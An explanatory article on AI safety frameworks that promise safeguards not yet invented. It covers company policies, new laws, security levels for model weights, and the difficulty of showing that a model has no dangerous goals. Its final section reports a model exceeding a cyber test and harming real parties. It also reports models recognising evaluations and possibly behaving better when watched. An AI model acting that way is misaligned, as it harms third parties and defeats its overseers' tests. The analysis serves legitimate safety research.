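# Safety commitments that depend on mitigation techniques not yet invented

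## What does it mean to commit to a safeguard that does not exist yet?

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised that, above certain levels of ability, they will develop or release a model only with adequate safeguards. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, whether through the company's computer security, the model's training or limits on what users can do with it. For the highest levels of ability, some of the promised safeguards have not been invented yet. A company that makes such a promise is betting that researchers will invent them in time, or accepting that its models will have to wait until they do. Governments have put other industries in a similar position. In 1970, for example, the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 percent when nobody was sure how they would do it.

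The AI promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish about their most advanced ("frontier") models. Each framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The abilities most often covered are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such arrangements were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of the practices into law.

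Much of what the frameworks require concerns model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it outputs. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor what users ask for, but both protections depend on the company keeping the weights to itself. Someone who steals them can train the refusals away. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the unlearning. Frameworks therefore tend to require both limits on what users can get out of the model and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights.

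### Where the if-then form came from

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first framework in September 2023. It credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (later METR), who were developing the general idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve.

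Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, later stated it as a formula in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the company delays the model until the mitigations are in place. His example is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The company may release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A company that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

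If-then commitments were attractive because people who disagreed about AI could accept them without first settling the disagreement. Someone who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two would expect the "then" to take effect soon. Someone who thought those capabilities were decades off, or imaginary, would expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

The designers of if-then commitments knew that the "then" might require a safeguard nobody could supply. METR wrote in 2023 that some imaginable capabilities would require protections "very far from what can be achieved today", and that these might depend on major advances in the basic science of AI safety, which could take a long and hard-to-predict time. It suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in those cases. Anthropic similarly warned in its policy of the same month that compliance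 at the higher levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs".

It is less clear what they hoped the promise would accomplish. Karnofsky's retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), lists three goals: to try out practices that regulation could later adopt, to build agreement about the risks, and to create "forcing functions" that would push developers to work on protections. A company that has said publicly that a model is unsafe without certain protections will work hard to get them, if only to avoid embarrassment. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite that made its policy less binding, so he had some stake in remembering it this way. METR's original text supports him only in part. It suggested a way out for a company whose rivals pressed ahead, but it also treated a developer's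 readiness to pause as a key component of a good policy, and a reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought the pause was the point. Whether such a promise serves mainly to encourage research or to hold back development matters a great deal once the research is late.

### The Seoul commitments

This form of commitment spread quickly. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each of the original signatories promised to set thresholds above which a model's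 risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also contains the most widely adopted answer to what happens when a safeguard is missing. In AGORA's copy, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no safeguard can bring its risks under the limits they have set.

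That promise appears strong, and it covers development as well as release, but the surrounding text qualifies it. It applies "in the extreme". The companies choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess whether a model stays below them. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. The signatories also promise to keep investing in their ability to find further mitigations, but they specify no amount or date. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

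Signatories were slow to publish their frameworks, even though this was the easiest part of the agreement. Only ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's list from December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

### The four parts of a commitment

Any promise of this type has a trigger, a required safeguard, a default rule and someone with the power to change its text, and it can fail at any of these points.

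The trigger is the condition that brings the requirement into force. In a framework it is usually a capability threshold, which is much easier to write than to test. Karnofsky's version concerns a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The threshold is crossed if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use substitutes, mostly sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Doubt can therefore be enough to set off the trigger, and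 somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough. Testing has also become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

A commitment can define the required safeguard as a list of measures, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, or as a result, such as a determined person reliably failing to get the information. A company can always carry out the listed measures, but they may not be enough. People who worry about these risks tend to prefer a result because it is harder to fake. However, committing to a result can require a company to produce a safeguard that nobody knows how to make.

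The default rule determines what happens if the trigger fires before the safeguard is ready. The company might have to stop or delay, or it might be allowed to proceed with a waiver or a report. This rule is a detail for an ordinary safeguard, but it is most of the commitment when the safeguard does not exist yet, because it is the only part the company can carry out if the safeguard is not ready in time.

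Finally, a company can change its own framework. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and Karnofsky says Anthropic could always revise its policy, though he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. An escape clause is narrower than a general power to amend. In METR's 2023 version, a developer could continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. That would be humiliating, and I suspect few companies would do it if they could amend the policy instead.

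 Carmakers who wanted a different limit in the 1970s had to persuade somebody else to change it.

### Three ways for a safeguard to be missing

Sometimes nobody has written the standard that the safeguard must meet. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for the upper level, called Critical. Under the framework, the company was to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified them.

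Sometimes the standard specifies a result that nobody knows how to achieve. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence that a model is safe, which it described as "generally not possible today".

Sometimes a method exists but is unproven, or impractical at the scale of a working business. One example is protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, the strictest form of which is called SL5. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development or taking a nearly as drastic step, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

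These gaps call for different work. A company can write a missing standard at any time, but it will be tempted to write one that matches what it already has. Where no method is known, money and talented people make a discovery more likely, but they can't guarantee it by a given date. Proving a method or making it practical mostly takes engineering and money, and a deadline is most likely to help there.

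A safeguard can also move from one condition to another. In 2024 Karnofsky called it an open problem to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and he saw no guarantee of a solution by any particular time. Training methods improved in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. By then developers had methods that helped, but none they could show to be sufficient.

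### Technology-forcing rules

Lawmakers have long set standards that industry cannot yet meet, a practice usually called technology forcing. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines a technology-forcing standard by three features. The regulator sets an emissions limit and a deadline for industry to reach it. The regulator leaves the choice of technology open. The technology is not yet in wide commercial use, although an experiment or a pilot has shown that it works.

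The committee's definition of technology forcing requires a method that already works on a small scale, so it covers only the mildest of the gaps that AI developers face. Other writers use the term more loosely. Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) applies it to standards for which no technology existed when the law passed. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 act, spoke of asking industries to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time". The looser sense is the one relevant to AI. In that sense, lawmakers set a legal standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry will develop what it needs.

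It was once unclear whether a government could require a safeguard that did not exist yet. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. In 1976 the US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Union Electric v. EPA*, a case about power plants, and upheld emission limits that no feasible commercial technology could yet meet.

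The main difference in form between these laws and the AI frameworks is the trigger. A technology-forcing law sets a calendar date, such as 1975 in the 1970 act, so everyone concerned knows how long they have. An AI framework takes effect when a model reaches a specified capability, and nobody controls when that will happen. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so a company that wants its safeguards ready in time must forecast its own deadline.

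Unlike a fixed deadline, such as the one carmakers faced in 1975, a deadline tied to a dangerous capability may never arrive, in which case the company never has to provide the safeguard. But the company also brings the deadline closer through its main business, which is improving its models. The faster they improve, the sooner the safeguard is due and the less time the company's safety researchers have to develop it.

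A deadline also lets outsiders check progress. In 1973 anyone could ask whether the carmakers were on course, and when they fell behind, Congress or the regulator had to postpone the deadline publicly. An AI company has no such deadline, so if its safeguards are late, it can decide that the model has not crossed the threshold, decide that its existing protections are good enough, or amend the policy. Outsiders can read an amended policy, but they may never learn that the company interpreted a test result generously.

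## What do company frameworks and laws require when a safeguard is missing?

At the highest capability levels, the large developers' frontier safety frameworks tend to contain either a clear description of the safeguard a dangerous model needs or a firm promise to stop if that safeguard is not ready, but not both. Companies that promise to stop are vague about what would let them start again. Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe the safeguards more fully, but they present the hardest parts as advice to the whole industry, and neither has promised unconditionally to wait for them.

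Several companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*. OpenAI has two documents. The Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

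| Developer | Highest trigger | Safeguard | If it is not ready | Unfinished research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can replace all its research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Company plan: logging, alignment tests, security research. Advice to industry: a strong argument for safety, and roughly SL4 security | Delay only in certain scenarios that depend on rivals | Cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on safeguards |
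| OpenAI | Critical level (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | Not yet specified | Halt further development | Halt lasts until OpenAI specifies the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 security, recommended to the whole field, and a safety case | No external or high-risk internal use until Google accepts the remaining risk | May choose specific safeguards once a model reaches the level |
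| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control | Enough mitigation to bring the risk below critical (version 1.1) | Stop development (version 1.1) | "Future work" section on research and investment |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Not fixed in advance | Pause development and deployment | Pause lasts until mitigation practices catch up |
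| Amazon | AI can fully automate the development of frontier models | "Appropriate" safeguards | No deployment | Deployment waits until Amazon finds further safeguards |
| xAI | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas, including loss of control | Mitigations in line with the EU Code of Practice | Under the Code, proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Promised continual revision (December 2025 version) |
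| Shanghai AI Laboratory | "Red lines" for severe risks | Stronger mitigations from a lower "yellow line" upward | Suspend development or deployment | Yellow lines serve as early warnings |

SL4 is the second-highest grade of protection for model weights on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, the highest trigger concerns AI that does AI research, but their requirements differ. Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 once the pace of AI progress doubles, if automated research is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind places a substantial acceleration of AI progress at a lower level, for which it recommends only SL3, and reserves SL4 for the full automation of a research team. The two companies could therefore recommend different security for model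 weights in response to the same speed-up.

### How companies write about safeguards they do not have

The simplest approach is to leave the top level undefined and promise to define it later. Anthropic did this with its higher AI Safety Levels in 2023. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Google DeepMind takes a milder version of this approach in its framework, explaining that it cannot always anticipate what safeguards future models will need and so may choose them when a model reaches the level in question.

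This is honest, and a detailed list drawn up years ahead might well be wrong. But a company that waits until then will have a finished model it wants to sell, so a lenient standard will be more tempting. Google DeepMind tries to gain time by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan. The plan may simply raise the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level.

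Most of the frameworks require an outcome but don't specify how to achieve it. Google DeepMind requires the "residual risk", meaning the risk left after safeguards, to be acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI likewise will not deploy a model under its governance framework if the residual risk is too high. Anthropic says it moved away from lists of required controls because they were too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

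A commitment to an outcome still applies when the methods change, but someone has to judge whether the company has achieved it, and in these frameworks that is usually the company itself. In the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the April update but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic concedes the wider problem that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

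Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring, even of its written reasoning, cannot reliably determine whether it is evading human control. A claim that such a model poses acceptable risk would have to rest on something other than monitoring, which is one of the main ways developers try to keep such models safe. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

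An outcome requirement may also apply to only part of a company's work. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards for external release and for high-risk uses inside the company, but not for further development. So it could keep training a model that it had no safe way to release, as long as it judged the security of the weights adequate. This is reasonable if the danger comes from customers, but much less reassuring if it comes from the model itself or from what the company might build next with the model's help.

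Some companies list the research they intend to do. Meta's framework has a section on future work that sets out areas for research and investment. Anthropic goes further with a public roadmap, which gives each goal a target date and usually an estimate of how likely the company is to achieve it. These are not binding commitments, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

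Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) report mixed results. About three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters as well as outside experts could. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. For a project on extreme security, Anthropic planned to complete an inventory of the components it would need, with a preliminary estimate of cost and time, by 15 May 2026. It later moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. By October it had built prototypes and an inventory, but had done little work on the physical security controls.

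The roadmap makes delays visible, which most frameworks don't. But the delayed goal was an inventory and a preliminary analysis, not the finished safeguard. A company can meet all its research goals and still be far from having the safeguard.

Other companies forbid further work until an adequate safeguard exists. OpenAI applied this rule to its Critical level, and Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Meta's version 1.1 required it to stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not mitigate. This is the strongest default rule on paper, and a company can adopt it without knowing anything about the eventual safeguard.

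A halt's value then depends on what ends it. OpenAI's ends as soon as the company has written its standard. Microsoft's lasts until mitigation practices have caught up with the risk. This is a better test, but Microsoft decides when it has been met. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the company would protect a halted model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

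### Turning a requirement into advice

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 security for a model that can automate AI research, but says the field as a whole must take this on. Its own rule, however, allows it to proceed with weaker security if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what rivals apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

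The reasoning is that one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals take none. A thief who cannot steal Google's model may be able to steal an equally capable one from another company. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

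This argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models. If one company is clearly ahead, its model can only be stolen from that company, so its security matters a great deal whatever its rivals do. Under its policy, Anthropic promises that if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and it has not yet matched their protections.

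In the remaining case, which is the most awkward and perhaps the most likely, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in this case, but it says it would strongly consider a pause, and it requires itself to publish an account of the risks. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, must both approve the risk report. The evidence needed to trigger a delay is also hard to get, because it concerns what rivals have built or are about to build in private.

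*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a halt under the policy, but Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's new measures as voluntary.

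### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

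A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. It would have scored 75 percent on governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore have improved their governance a great deal by copying one another, but none analysed risk well enough to be a good model.

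The study found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. Companies also tended to promise to "develop" safeguards without specifying them in advance. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who had the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they were willing to accept, without which a promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level means little.

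These scores are based on companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its text. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgment. A company that could specify its safeguards but prefers not to may get the same low score as one that can't specify them because they don't exist.

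The ranking is also dated, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have issued new frameworks since the study. The Anthropic policy that ranked first still contained the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### What the law adds

Lawmakers have largely built on these frameworks instead of designing their own safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The three laws make the frameworks harder to ignore, but companies still decide most of what goes into them.

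The European rules come closest to requiring a halt. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. A developer can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

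Under that chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as a series of capability tiers. It must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and describe in general terms what safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company gives this estimate to the EU's AI Office, and that partly makes up for the lack of a calendar date.

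The company may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must act before it proceeds, such as by adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market. If no adequate safeguard exists, this should lead to a halt, or at least a much narrower release. The weakness is that the company both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgment about whether the model meets them. However, the Commission can disagree, and the AI Act gives it power to require risk reduction or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company therefore risks more by reading its own rules generously than it would under a purely voluntary framework.

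California took a lighter approach in *SB 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. California State Assembly analysts summarised these risks as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and, before release or extensive internal use, reviews whether they are adequate. SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for the safeguards, and a developer can comply without promising to stop when a safeguard is missing.

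A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), failure to meet California's publication, reporting or framework requirements can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A violation is hardest to identify when a promise includes words like "appropriate" or "acceptable".

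A company can also change its promise. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's permission, and the new version can be less strict. A developer that expects to miss its own standard can therefore lower that standard beforehand. The publicity may deter some companies, but the fine applies only to those that break a promise still in force.

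SB 53 may discourage strong promises, since a vague framework gives the attorney general less to enforce. Companies can also limit their exposure by keeping their legal documents separate from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt at the Critical level, for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. xAI instead presented one document, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), as both its safety policy and its means of complying with California law. A court might still treat a false statement about a voluntary policy as misleading, but the penalty for breaking one's own framework applies most clearly to the document written to comply with SB 53.

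New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now takes much the same approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban.

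None of these laws requires a company to develop a particular safeguard that does not exist. Only the European system has a general rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable, and it applies to most developers through a voluntary code. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to halt only if it has promised to do so and has not withdrawn the promise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would go beyond risk assessments and testing by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and setting speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic has begun with a small limit of its own. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). A waiting period is much easier to promise than a missing safeguard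 because a company can obey it without inventing anything. Two weeks may be long enough to run more tests, but it is very little time to solve a research problem that the tests uncover.

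## Which safeguards are missing, and how close are they?

Developers cannot yet supply four of the safeguards that matter most for very capable models. These are security that can stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, evidence that a model has no dangerous goals, resistance to misuse by skilled and well-funded attackers, and protections that still work after a developer publishes the weights. Weight security has the clearest path, because engineers have specified much of what they need to build and have set a target of 2028 or 2029. Evidence about a model's goals is in the worst position. Researchers do not agree on how to measure those goals, and some of their methods are getting weaker as models improve.

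### Protecting model weights from states

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and RAND lists the minimum measures each level would probably require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
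|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Tightly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
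| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. The most capable states can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the few targets they care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5-type operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

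In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The obstacle was mostly development work. RAND left out measures that needed novel research, but many of the remaining ones did not exist as products, such as specialised hardware that would let a company serve a model to customers without exposing the weights.

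The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to close this gap with security engineers from the leading AI companies. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and new chips. Under the draft, a model's weights sit in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. The draft also physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, this limit would make them hard to steal even if a thief had beaten every other protection.

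This would create difficulties beyond the building costs. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may make such training infeasible. They also found that current AI chips fall short of the standard, partly because manufacturers do not design them to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to reach a chip, so companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

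The draft also includes a research problem of the kind RAND avoided. Data from outside can carry hidden attacks on a model, and nobody can reliably detect attacks by a sophisticated adversary. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to isolate and screen incoming data, but they write that fully addressing the threat will take breakthroughs that may not come. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers.

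Today's security is well short of this. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that both companies were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic says it has met the automated-research threshold. If the sources are right, its security is at least one level below what it recommends to the industry for that threshold.

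Forecasts of when SL5 will be possible differ by a few years. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, wrote that the United States was "years away" from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought they were unlikely without government support. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimated that the research and development would take up to five years. The Task Force's target is more optimistic, but may still be too late. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 is mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

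Companies also have weak reasons to hurry. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and that heavy spending on security puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same. Because a company's promise to itself changes neither incentive, this is an argument for government money or a legal requirement.

To test whether a company has reached SL5, Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which American intelligence agencies and military hackers attack it with the methods a hostile state would use, including physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees. Surviving several of these would be good evidence of SL5, though not proof. RAND's experts agreed that failure would mean someone else obtaining the weights, but they disagreed about how well defenses would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would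 stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

Even complete success would protect only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the methods that make models better, some of which an employee could reveal in a brief conversation. A state that learned enough of these methods and had the computing power could train a comparable model.

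### Evidence that a model has no dangerous goals

Security measures guard against danger from outside, but a very capable model might itself pursue aims that its developer did not intend. A company would want strong evidence against this before giving the model much freedom to act. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

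In a recent AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

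In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why by putting the model into simulated copies of the original test. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

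Bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such behaviour, and their results support this advice, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would usually suspect that it was being tested. Suppose a test would expose a dangerous model half the time if the model believed the situation was real. If dangerous models always believed this, a pass would halve the odds that the model being tested is dangerous. But if a dangerous model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, and behaves well whenever it does, the test will expose it only 2 percent of the time, and a pass will barely lower the odds.

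The 96 percent figure is real, but it measures something weaker than a belief that a test is under way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's research, it is the share of runs in one pre-release test in which the later Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model may also behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. If companies could show that a model did this, its awareness of tests would matter much less.

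Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, can help here. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge then scores how far the model's internal awareness of a test shaped what it did. Awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

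That complaint seems fair to me, and a safety argument would need the missing estimate most. Interpretability is also better suited to finding something than to ruling it out. Researchers checking whether a model suspects it is being tested know roughly what to look for. To show that a model has no dangerous goal, they would need to know that their tools would have found one, whatever form it took.

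These difficulties have already produced a disagreement over whether models are improving. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same good scores, so more tests of the same kind will not settle the question.

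Evidence of alignment differs from an ordinary engineering target because there is no agreed way to measure a model's goals, in the laboratory or outside it. Regulators in the 1970s could measure a car's emissions. Cars, like models, can be built to behave differently when tested, and Volkswagen sold diesels that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers were able to discover this because they could measure the same pollutants on the open road as in the laboratory.

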